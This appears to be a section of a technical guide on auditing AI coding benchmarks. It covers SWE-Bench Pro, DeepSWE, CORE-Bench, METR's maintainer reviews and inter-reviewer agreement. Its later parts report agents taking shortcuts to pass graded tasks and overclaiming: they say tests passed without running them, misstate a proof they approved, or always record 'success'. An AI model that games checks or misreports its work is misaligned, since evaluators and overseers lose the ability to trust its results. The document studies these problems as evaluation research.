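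The biggest difference is in overly strict tests, where OpenAI found 49 and Wang and colleagues found 1. This is partly because Wang and colleagues' category covers only literal values such as error messages. The name of a helper function, as in the pylint task, does not seem to count. It is hard to check how many tasks appear in both lists because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, neither of OpenAI's audits came with an audit trail.

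To measure how much the mismatches affect scores, Wang and colleagues also removed the 68 tasks and recalculated the pass rates of all 131 systems. The rates rose by only 2.77 percentage points on average, with individual changes ranging from a fall of 0.24 points to a rise of 4.49. Even so, 84 systems changed rank, though most moved by only one or two places.

Why did removing almost 14% of the tasks raise scores by less than 3 points? The systems were already solving many of the mismatched tasks. For a given system, the rise in score equals the share of tasks removed multiplied by the difference between its pass rates on matched and mismatched tasks:

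2.77 points = 0.136 × difference, so the average difference is about 20 points.

The systems therefore passed the mismatched tasks about 20 percentage points less often than the others. Wang and colleagues caution that their results show correlation, not causation, so some of that gap may exist because the mismatched tasks are harder. Counting every flawed task as a pass would raise the score far more than the evidence supports.

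### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks and had shown fewer signs that models had memorised the answers. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public set then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Verdent reports that on 8 July OpenAI published an audit of that set and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra also dates the audit to July.

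The audit started with an automated filter that examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks. It flagged 286 as possibly broken, and OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways.

In one review, agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task. They could read the repository, run the tests and study how models had failed. This helped them separate ordinary ambiguity, which nearby code often resolves, from requirements that nobody could have known. After the agents had made several independent passes over each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision.

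In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed an initial opinion from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before reading the pipeline's analysis or the models' transcripts. This order matters because a fluent explanation of why a task is broken can be hard to disregard. The engineers then assigned labels and severity ratings, and sent disagreements and uncertain cases for another review.

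| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Mainly tests that check too little | about 30 (4.1%) | about 69 (9.4%) |
| Other flaws | about 170 (23.3%) | about 180 (24.6%) |

All percentages are shares of the 731 tasks. OpenAI reports the figures in the first two rows, except for the task numbers in the second. The last row is calculated by subtraction. OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between the figures from the two reviews.

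The tasks in the second row matter because their tests check too little, which lets incomplete work pass rather than rejecting correct work. Without those tasks, the two reviews differ by only about 10 tasks, and both suggest that about a quarter of the benchmark has flaws that could reject correct solutions. This comparison is approximate because the engineers often gave a task several labels, so a task whose main problem is weak tests may also have an overly strict test.

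The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, which is reasonable agreement, although choosing several labels makes some overlap more likely. The engineers also saw the pipeline's analysis before finalising their labels, so the two reviews were not completely independent. The engineers and agents agreed better on whether a task was broken at all. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, presumably meaning the 200 that the agents had judged broken.

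Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. If the filter missed many flawed tasks, the true share of flawed tasks is above 30%. It probably missed more of the weak tests than the strict ones, since an incorrect solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

Models can also pass tasks that the engineers considered broken. A score of 80.3% corresponds to about 587 of the 731 tasks, but only 482 tasks were outside the broken group, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 tasks in it. Weak tests could account for up to about 69 of these passes. In the others, the model must have met the hidden requirement anyway, perhaps by making the same choice as the human developer or by reproducing a memorized fix. The 30% therefore can't be used to correct the pass rate.

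Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published the finding without labels for individual tasks. Without them, other evaluators can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate their scores, or check any of the judgements. OpenAI also did not recommend a replacement. The Decoder reports that OpenAI asked the industry to have experienced developers build new benchmarks.

### How well do models audit tests?

The SWE-Bench Pro audit suggests that agents can find most of the flawed tasks that engineers find. But the agents worked on a list that a filter had already narrowed, which is easier than searching a whole benchmark, and a researcher made the final decisions.

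Wang and colleagues tested this on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages other than Python. Two people had labelled every task independently and agreed very closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). After a third person resolved their disagreements, 73 tasks were labelled as mismatched. The researchers then gave several AI systems the same categories and documents.

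| Auditor | Mismatched tasks found, out of 73 | False alarms among 227 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 27 | 6 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 39 | 50 |
| PAIChecker with GPT-5.3-Codex | 55 | 9 |
| PAIChecker with Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 19 |

Codex was usually right when it reported a mismatch, but it missed almost two-thirds of the mismatches. Claude Code found more, but more than half of its reports were false. Claude Code's overall accuracy was 72%. An auditor that called every task sound would score 76%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether an auditor is useful.

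PAIChecker, the researchers' own system, did better by dividing the work among several agents. One checks whether the discussion under an issue added or changed a requirement. Another looks for pull requests that go beyond the issue and for tests that demand exact values. A third searches for earlier or later pull requests about the same problem. A coordinator then discards poorly supported findings, and a final agent checks the rest against the code.

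The coordinator addresses a weakness of simpler approaches, which can put a task in the nearest category even when it doesn't fit. In one task from the data-management tool DVC, the benchmark had paired an issue with an unrelated pull request because of a mistaken link. Two simpler approaches detected the mismatch but still filed the task under "did more than the issue asked". PAIChecker correctly put it under "other".

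On SWE-Gym, a larger set of 2,438 Python tasks, the best version of PAIChecker found 91% of the mismatches, and 91% of its alarms were correct. That is accurate enough to decide which tasks people should read first. But PAIChecker only reads documents and code, without writing an alternative solution and running the tests, so its findings still need the practical check described above. The human labels also used PAIChecker's own categories, so its score is weak evidence of how well it finds flaws outside them.

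Anyone using a model as the first filter should also have people review some of the tasks it didn't flag. With Codex in the table above, a reviewer who read only the flagged tasks would have seen 33 and missed 46 mismatches.

The same data suggest how much careful screening helps. People labelled 44.3% of SWE-Gym tasks and 24.3% of SWE-bench Multilingual tasks as mismatched, compared with 13.6% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where three reviewers had checked each task in 2024. The largest drop was in tasks with exact values missing from the issue, from 15.9% in SWE-Gym to 0.2% in Verified. Faulty human fixes were about equally common in all three sets, at 6% to 8%. That makes sense, because a reviewer who sees only the task can't easily know that the developers had to correct the fix later.

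### Datacurve's audit of individual runs

OpenAI and Wang et al. counted flawed tasks, but in May 2026 Datacurve estimated how often a harness wrongly passes or fails a run. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, its own new benchmark. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, for a total of 900 runs per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch had solved the problem.

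| Disagreement between judge and harness | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves, harness fails (false rejection) | 24% | 1.1% |
| Judge rejects, harness passes (false acceptance) | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Total | about 32% | 1.4% |

If these are shares of all runs, as the overall rate suggests, the judge found roughly 216 false rejections and 77 false acceptances on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with about 10 and 3 on DeepSWE. Datacurve's website gives slightly different figures for SWE-Bench Pro, 25% and 8%. Many of the false acceptances occurred because the published fix was recoverable, and a copied fix may be good code.

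The 32% total is a share of runs, so its closeness to OpenAI's estimate that 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken is mostly a coincidence. The 24% is far above METR's estimate for SWE-bench Verified.

The 900 runs are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 900. One flawed test can fail many runs of the same task. The missing Flipt data files caused 29 runs to fail, and if those were all false rejections, that task accounts for more than 3 of the 24 percentage points. In the extreme case, where the harness is wrong on either every run of a task or none, the sample amounts to 30 observations, and the 95% confidence interval around 24% runs from about 12% to 41%. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, but it is certainly larger than the 3 points either way that 900 independent runs would give.

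The judge also makes mistakes, and this method counts each one as a harness error. But random mistakes would affect both benchmarks, and the judge and the harness disagreed on only 1.4% of DeepSWE runs. Random mistakes alone are therefore unlikely to explain the 32% disagreement rate on SWE-Bench Pro.

A systematic bias is harder to rule out. A judge that relied mainly on the prompt could approve patches that ignored the project's conventions. This would happen more often on SWE-Bench Pro if its tests depend more on such conventions. The judge and the tests could also be wrong in the same way, and the run would then count as agreement.

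In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), one of the company's engineers, says the review used human experts as well as a model judge. The talk's published notes add that Datacurve's later technical report describes the result as disagreement between the tests and the judge. That description is more accurate than "error rate". Shi doesn't say in the talk how many runs the experts checked.

Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells training data for coding models, and the audit compares a rival benchmark with Datacurve's. OpenAI's later audit supports the general claim that many SWE-Bench Pro tests are faulty, but nobody outside Datacurve has confirmed the 1.1% figure.

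DeepSWE probably rejects correct solutions less often, because its 113 tasks are original and their tests check observable behaviour. Shi's example is a request to support both synchronous and asynchronous hooks (code that a program calls at a set point and, in the asynchronous case, has to wait for). A behavioural test calls the public function both ways and checks the outcome, whatever the internal functions are named. However, a behavioural test can still require something that the prompt never mentioned.

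*Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) seems to be the only outside test of the graders. Kim ran all 113 reference solutions, which took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. All of them failed on the first attempt. Kim suspected a shared fault, since 113 independent defects were hardly plausible, and found that the machine was missing a Docker component. After Kim installed it, 109 solutions passed and 4 failed, and those 4 failed again when run alone.

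Kim did not determine why. The tasks could be broken, the tests could be flaky, or a dependency could have changed. If the harness rejects every solution to those four tasks, the problem would affect 3.5% of the benchmark, more than Datacurve's 1.1%. The two results are still compatible, because a random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time. Kim's check can't show whether the tests reject other correct solutions, so it doesn't confirm or refute the 1.1%.

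Two weeks later, Datacurve released an update. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the company fixed dependencies that had changed and removed flaky tests on some tasks, but it does not list the tasks. Scores for most of the ten configurations tested on both versions changed by less than 4 percentage points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. The update also changed how agents work with Git and moved grading to a separate container, so it is unclear how much of that rise came from better tests.

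Other organisations' use of DeepSWE doesn't amount to an audit. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June because models could copy solutions from the project history. Epoch AI lists DeepSWE scores but takes them from Datacurve's public leaderboard. A proper check would be fairly easy, since Datacurve lets anyone browse the runs behind its scores. Independent programmers could read a random sample of failed runs and judge how many had solved the task.

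## Setting up the manual review

The result of a manual review depends on which runs the evaluator picks, what question the reviewers answer, and what they know about each run. These points are best settled in writing before anyone opens a patch.

### Correct or mergeable?

A reviewer can judge whether a patch does what the task asked without breaking anything else, or whether a maintainer would merge it. Only the first judgment is a check on the harness, because the second also depends on style, documentation, added tests and how much unrelated code the patch touches.

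One task in the FrontierCode benchmark asks for a new function, LOG_WARNING, that prints every warning in a C++ project. Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and then wrote the remaining lines directly to standard error. Users see the same text either way. But if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its output, the remaining lines will still go to standard error, so the project's maintainer made this a reason to reject the patch. A reviewer should record such a patch as correct but not mergeable.

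Merged code doesn't always do what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured the speed of 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written for slow software. Eighteen met its criterion for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. The tests that came with the merged fixes often couldn't have caught this, since in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the unfixed code.

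The review form therefore needs a separate column for each question. If a reviewer writes only "reject", nobody can tell afterwards whether the harness passed an incorrect patch or the reviewer disliked the variable names.

### Choosing the sample

Reviewers should check both passes and failures, because the harness can be wrong about either. The evaluator should draw a random sample from each group and record the size of each group and each sample to calculate a corrected pass rate later.

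Patches for the same task are run against the same tests and often contain the same mistake, so reviewing fifty patches from fifty different tasks is more informative than reviewing fifty from ten.

Some submissions need tidying before review. In its 2026 study, METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches, since nobody had told the agents to delete them. It also excluded about 2% of the patches because they were corrupted. The same clean-up should apply to every model, as with repairs to the harness.

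It helps to mix in some patches of known quality, such as human reference solutions and deliberately broken ones, without telling the reviewers which they are. These patches serve as positive and negative controls for the reviewers, like the controls used for the harness.

### Hiding the model and the harness verdict

Someone who knows that a patch failed will look harder for a bug, and someone who expects good work from a particular model may read its code more generously. Reviewers should therefore record their own verdict before they see the model's name or the harness verdict.

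Complete blinding is difficult. METR didn't tell its maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch, but it acknowledges that they could sometimes have guessed from the style, or recognised a human patch that their project had merged years before. Because the maintainers lacked working test tools, METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. Knowing this may have made them less likely to look for functional bugs, though METR didn't measure the effect.

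Reviewers can also be influenced by their own earlier decisions when they see several models' attempts at the same task. To address this, METR sent out the patches in waves, with no issue appearing twice in the same wave. It found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient over time. The chance of a merge rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7.

### Writing the rubric

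A rubric is a written list of what a patch must do to count as correct. Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) showed how much the rubric matters in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. They had three engineers judge 52 AI-written patches for five bugs. All 52 patches made the originally failing test pass. Each engineer wrote a rubric for every bug, judged the patches against it, and then judged them again with a colleague's rubric.

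The researchers measured agreement with kappa (1 is perfect agreement).

| Verdicts compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Three engineers, each using their own rubric | 0.31 |
| The same engineer, using two different rubrics | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two engineers using the same rubric | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Three new engineers using shared, improved rubrics | 0.66 |

The second row shows that engineers who changed rubrics disagreed with their own earlier verdicts almost as much as they disagreed with each other. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the criteria rather than from how well people read code.

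The improved rubrics state the cause of the bug, list the requirements for a fix and give examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. The engineers designed this format by studying their disagreements over the same 52 patches, so the agreement score of 0.66 may be slightly too high. In a larger trial with 115 patches for 48 bugs, three reviewers agreed unanimously on 70.4% of the patches. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement, was 0.60.

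A rubric can be too strict, just as a test can. The paper's sample rubric concerns a variable that a program reads before its value is set. It fairly requires the right starting value, but it also requires a particular C++ syntax for setting it. A patch that sets the same value another way would work, so a review of correctness should drop the syntax requirement.

Language models often make this mistake when they draft rubrics. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the bug reports and the human fixes, and people then had to correct 44 of its 50 drafts. They removed unnecessary constraints from 31 and loosened 10 that were tied too closely to the human fix. Of the patches that human reviewers considered valid, a model judge recognised 66% when using the uncorrected drafts and 93% when using the corrected rubrics.

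The reviewers' remaining disagreements suggest what else to write down. They initially disagreed on 34 of the 115 patches, for these reasons:

| Reason for the disagreement | Patches |
|---|---|
| Someone overlooked a requirement in the rubric | 15 |
| They disagreed about whether to accept unnecessary changes | 9 |
| The rubric was unclear or incomplete | 8 |
| They disagreed about whether the code worked | 2 |

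Reviewers are less likely to overlook a requirement if they have to tick each one separately on the form. The rule for handling unnecessary changes should be set before the review starts. In a review of correctness, such changes should count against a patch only if they break something.

Before the real review starts, every reviewer should try the rubric on a few practice patches of varying quality. FrontierCode uses a similar check, in which each task's author writes four solutions that should receive widely different scores.

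### Measuring agreement between reviewers

At least two reviewers should judge part of the sample independently. The obvious measure is the percentage of patches on which they agree, but two people who accepted patches at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what chance would produce, given how often each reviewer accepts a patch.

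Suppose two reviewers judge 100 patches from a mixed sample and another 100 that are mostly wrong. These numbers are invented.

| | Mixed sample | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first reviewer accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second reviewer accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Both reject | 40 | 78 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 78.9% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

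In the mixed sample, each reviewer accepts half of the patches. By chance, both would accept 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% and both would reject another 25%, so the expected agreement is 50%. The observed agreement is 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

In the other sample, each reviewer accepts only 12% of the patches. The agreement expected by chance is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88, or 78.9%, so kappa is close to zero even though the reviewers still agree on 80 patches.

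A sample of harness failures can easily look like the second column, because most failed code really is wrong. The low kappa is a useful warning that the reviewers' count of false rejections would be very unreliable, since they agreed on only 2 of the 22 patches that at least one of them accepted. *Demo* (2025) also found that language models labelling text agreed often but had low kappas in a category where one label dominated. Evaluators should therefore calculate kappa separately for passes and failures and publish the four counts behind it.

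*Demo* gives 0.60 as a common minimum for kappa and notes that many texts set it at 0.80. The higher standard may be hard to reach with patches. In *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025), pairs of people judging automatically generated bug fixes had an average kappa of about 0.60. Small samples make kappa imprecise. Even with the 100 patches in the mixed sample above, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76.

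A single kappa for the whole review can also hide where the disagreements are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined human ratings of software-engineering work and found that the overall figure for commit messages (short descriptions of code changes) hid substantial disagreement on nearly half of the items. Listing the disputed patches by task can reveal clusters, which may point to an unclear task description.

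High agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, since both may misunderstand the task in the same way. The patches of known quality can help reveal such shared misunderstandings.

### Settling disputes and running the code

The evaluator should save each reviewer's verdicts before any discussion and calculate kappa from those. Once reviewers have discussed a disagreement, their verdicts are no longer independent.

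At Google, the three reviewers discussed each disputed patch until they agreed on a verdict. This is reasonable, but the most confident reviewer may sway the others. The evaluator can instead give both written arguments to a third reviewer without saying who wrote them. If a dispute remains open, the evaluator can mark the patch as unresolved and calculate the pass rate twice, counting unresolved patches first as passes and then as failures.

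Reviewers can settle many disputes about correctness more easily by running the code. If two reviewers disagree about how a patch handles an empty file, one of them can create an empty file and try it. Reviewers should therefore have the same container that the harness uses, with the project and its dependencies installed. They can run the project's existing tests and write their own. They should see the harness's hidden tests only after recording a first verdict, because running those tests reveals what the harness decided.

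A reviewer who only reads a patch can misjudge it. The model judge in the Google study read patches but didn't run them, and it cited compilation errors when rejecting five patches that had all built and passed the test for the bug.

Even running the code once may not be enough. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark discussed below, one task's code gave the same answer in three runs. Several agents then failed the task without any visible mistake. When the developers ran the code twice more, the answer changed, so the task had no single correct answer to grade against.

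### METR's two studies of mergeability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run two reviews of whether maintainers would merge AI-written code. The smaller, *Research Update* (August 2025), used 18 tasks from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

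METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches, one per task. They checked core functionality, added tests, documentation, formatting and general code quality, and considered a patch mergeable only if it had no problem in any of them.

| Harness verdict | Patches reviewed | Core functionality correct | Mergeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Fail | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers agreed with the harness on whether the core functionality worked in 14 of the 15 patches, but they would have merged none of the 15. Among other problems, the four patches that passed the harness all lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of those four mergeable. These results are only suggestive because there were so few patches, and the reviewers didn't work on the two projects.

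The March 2026 study recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, taken from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

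The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes. They gave a reason for any rejection, estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, and rated their confidence. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, since the agents' instructions hadn't asked for proper ones. This made the standard more lenient than in the first study, where inadequate tests alone ruled out 14 of the 15 patches.

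Judging by the counts for each model, 265 of the 296 patches appear to have passed the harness. METR left the other 31, which had failed, out of the main analysis and assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the harness.

METR found that the harness pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than the merge rate, averaged over the five models. But maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the same projects had already merged. They accepted only 32 of these (68%).

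The adjustment divides the maintainers' merge rate by that 68%. If they accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The harness pass rate stays the same because all the human patches pass the harness. The adjustment reduces the gap from 34.9 to 24.2 points.

The two gaps imply the average rates, which METR's summary doesn't state. The harness passed about 58% of attempts, while the maintainers would have merged about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it. They would have merged roughly 40% of the patches that passed the harness, still far below the 68% for human patches.

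How much to trust the adjusted figure depends on several assumptions:

- **Good AI patches face the same risk of rejection as good human ones.** This would be wrong if maintainers recognised some human patches and treated them more kindly, or if AI-written code irritated them in ways that have little to do with quality.
- **Maintainers never accept a bad patch by mistake.** The adjustment corrects only for wrongful rejections. If they sometimes accept bad patches too, the adjusted merge rate is too high and the true gap is larger.
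- **The 68% is accurate.** With only 47 human patches, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Using those values instead would give a gap of roughly 15 or 29 points. METR's published standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include this uncertainty.

The size of the gap is therefore less certain than it looks, but the gap remains under any plausible baseline. It also doesn't depend entirely on the maintainers' strict final decisions. They rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, which suggests that many of the rejections of those patches were over details. When METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the adjusted results were very similar.

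The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so these data can't distinguish a strict maintainer from a demanding project. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so kappa can't be calculated for them either.

None of these gaps is a false-acceptance rate, because the maintainers also rejected working code for poor quality. METR reports, for example, that GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The merge rate alone would not have shown the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. That rate barely changed, but many patches that would previously have failed the harness now passed it and fell short only on quality.

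METR also found that the merge rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the harness pass rate, but it considers this weak evidence. When it looked only at models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write mergeable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments.

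### Regrading the failures on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. In its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent receives a paper's code and data and must install the necessary software, run the code, and answer questions about the results. The harness compares the answers with stored values instead of running tests on new code, but it can still reject correct work.

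In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of CORE-Bench's developers, described a manual regrading in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini had run Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold and noticed that the harness was rejecting some correct answers. After three days of checking, the developers raised the score from 78% to 95%.

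Some errors came from how the harness allowed for random variation. The developers had run each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run. With three runs, this interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the average. But if all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is zero and so is the width of the interval. An answer that differs in the last decimal place because of floating-point rounding then counts as wrong.

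Other errors came from questions with more than one valid answer. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give several examples from their later review of the benchmark. One question asks for an accuracy that appears unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure, and the harness accepted only the rounded value. Another asks for the colour of a line that has different colours in two plots. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) also found that many CORE-Bench questions don't specify how many digits to report, so correct answers fail.

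The reported task counts differ by only one task, or about 2 percentage points. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists scores of 77.78% before the regrading and 95.5% after it, which correspond to 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44. According to Kapoor's post, the developers accepted the answers on 8 tasks and removed one task because its data was no longer online. Adding those 8 to the original 35 gives 43 passes, not 42. The figures would fit if the removed task had originally counted as a pass, or if one of the eight had already passed.

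Only part of Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% came from regrading. It scored 42% with the developers' own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Claude Code under the same automatic grading, so that increase reflects better answers. The rise from 78% to 95% came from regrading the same answers and dropping one task. The leaderboard shows a manually validated score for only one entry, so the other systems may have false rejections that nobody has corrected.

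According to Kapoor, many of these grading errors had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark came out. An agent that can't install the software never gives a correct answer in an unexpected form. A harness that seemed accurate with weak models therefore needs another review when stronger models arrive.

### Why the two reviews moved scores in opposite directions

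METR's review lowered the scores and the CORE-Bench regrading raised them. These results are compatible because the two reviews addressed different questions about different parts of the opening table of harness verdicts and correct solutions.

| | METR, March 2026 | CORE-Bench, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would a maintainer merge this patch? | Is this answer correct? |
| Verdicts reviewed for the new score | Harness passes | Harness failures |
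| Verdicts left unchanged | Failures | Passes |
| Change in the score | 24.2 points down, after adjustment | About 18 points up |

METR's main analysis could only turn passes into failures, and the CORE-Bench regrading, apart from removing one task, could only turn failures into passes. The direction of each change was therefore almost fixed before the review began, and only its size was in doubt. A later section explains the arithmetic of such one-sided reviews.

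The CORE-Bench developers later looked at the passes too. Nadgir and colleagues used language models to search the agents' logs and checked the results by hand. They looked for correct work in tasks the harness had marked as failed, and checked whether the agent had reproduced the paper and done the right calculation in tasks marked as passed.

The reviewers found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks, including 7 with faulty grading and 4 that were unsolvable. On 20 tasks, including 4 of those 15, an agent could get the right answer without doing the intended work, often because one of the supplied files already contained the result. In one case, an agent could guess a plotted line's label from its colour, because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order.

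The 95% therefore corrects for the false rejections but may include passes that the agent didn't earn. The developers removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10, and Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 89.7% on the resulting 39-task version. This shows that the model's high score didn't depend entirely on the shortcuts, although the 89.7% isn't a direct correction of the 95% because many of the tasks are different.

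### One issue in 27

METR used the 31 failed patches it left out of its main analysis to estimate that the harness wrongly rejected valid work on 1 issue in 27, or 3.7%. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, described in the previous section, found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it reviewed. Both findings can be right because METR and OpenAI used different samples, counted different units and applied different standards.

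METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, covered only three projects, and weren't chosen at random. OpenAI selected tasks because its model o3 kept failing them. A faulty test is a more likely explanation when a capable model fails the same task repeatedly than when any one of five models fails once.

The two organisations also counted different things. METR counted an issue only if a maintainer approved a patch that the harness had failed. OpenAI counted a task if its tests or description were seriously flawed, whether or not anyone had submitted a correct solution. A task with an unfair test that received only wrong patches would therefore count for OpenAI but not for METR.

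METR's standard was also stricter about the code. A working patch with poor style would normally not count as a wrongful rejection, because the maintainer wouldn't merge it. The maintainers accepted only about 40% of the patches that passed the harness. If they accepted working patches among the failures at a similar rate, the one patch they approved would suggest that two or three of the 27 issues, or about 9%, had a working patch. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single case. Even if the 27 issues had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 3.7% (one of 27) would run from 0.1% to 19%.

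METR's results barely changed when it corrected them for a 3.7% error rate, so the figure matters little for its own purpose. But the figure is only weak evidence that the SWE-bench Verified harness rarely rejects correct code. METR also relied on the 2024 screening for unfair tests, but OpenAI's audit, published about two weeks before METR's study, had found many that the screening missed.

Epoch AI has published a third estimate, that 5% to 10% of all SWE-bench Verified tasks are flawed. OpenAI's comparable figure for the whole benchmark is 16%, well above that range.

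## Checking a model's own verdict against the mechanical result

Manual review is too slow for most evaluators to check every run. The model's own account of its work is usually available for every run and takes almost no effort to collect. It is too unreliable to use as a grade, but comparing it with the harness verdict shows which runs are most worth reviewing.

### Three claims in one message

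If a model ends its work with the message "I ran the tests, they passed, and the bug is fixed," each of the three claims needs a different check.

| Claim | Example | Check it against |
|---|---|---|
| The model took an action | "I ran the tests" | The commands in the run's log |
| The model saw a result | "They passed" | The output in the run's log |
| The task is done | "The bug is fixed" | The harness verdict, and a reviewer if the two disagree |

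The log can show whether a model ran the tests and whether they passed, because both are events during the run, but it can't show whether the bug is fixed. A model can run the tests and accurately report that they passed, but still be wrong that the bug is fixed because those tests don't cover it. It can also fix the bug but falsely claim to have run the tests.

An overclaim is a statement that the model's own record contradicts, so a false claim of success is not always an overclaim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines the term in much the same way. Its definition doesn't require guessing the model's intentions and doesn't depend on whether the task succeeded.

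A log can show that a model opened a file, but not that it checked every line. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to approve a mathematical proof with one defective step. When the model approved the proof, it restated that step in its correct form, as if the file had contained that version, and reported checking the argument line by line. Evaluators should treat such claims of having checked something as unverifiable.

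### Collecting the self-reported verdict

Closing messages are hard to tabulate, so it helps to have the model fill in a short form as well:

- the verdict (success, failure or unsure)
- the commands it relied on, with the result of each
- anything it left unfinished or untested.

The form needs an "unsure" option because a model may have written a good fix that it couldn't test. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied such cases by breaking the environment of solvable repair tasks in twelve ways. In three of these setups, the agent can still edit the code but can't run the tests properly, and an honest agent saves its fix and sets a "verified" field to false. A form that offered only success and failure would force the agent to misreport a fix of unknown quality.

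The question about untested work also needs to be explicit. In the same study, agents could hand a blocked task to a person by filing a ticket. A language model rated 3,149 of these tickets and judged that 99.7% fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress or test status.

Before using a model's verdicts, the evaluator should check that they vary. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in email, shopping and other personal apps. Agents record "success" or "fail" when they finish. Two of the four agent designs always recorded "success", so Advani had to leave them out.

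Every model should get the same form after its last chance to edit the code. If the form comes earlier, the question about commands may prompt the model to run more tests, which would change the work under evaluation. The evaluator should store the completed form, the closing message and the patch before grading starts, and the model should never see the harness verdict.

### Checking the log

A script can do much of the first check. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares each final message with the agent's command log and counts the runs in which the agent claims that the tests pass but never ran any.

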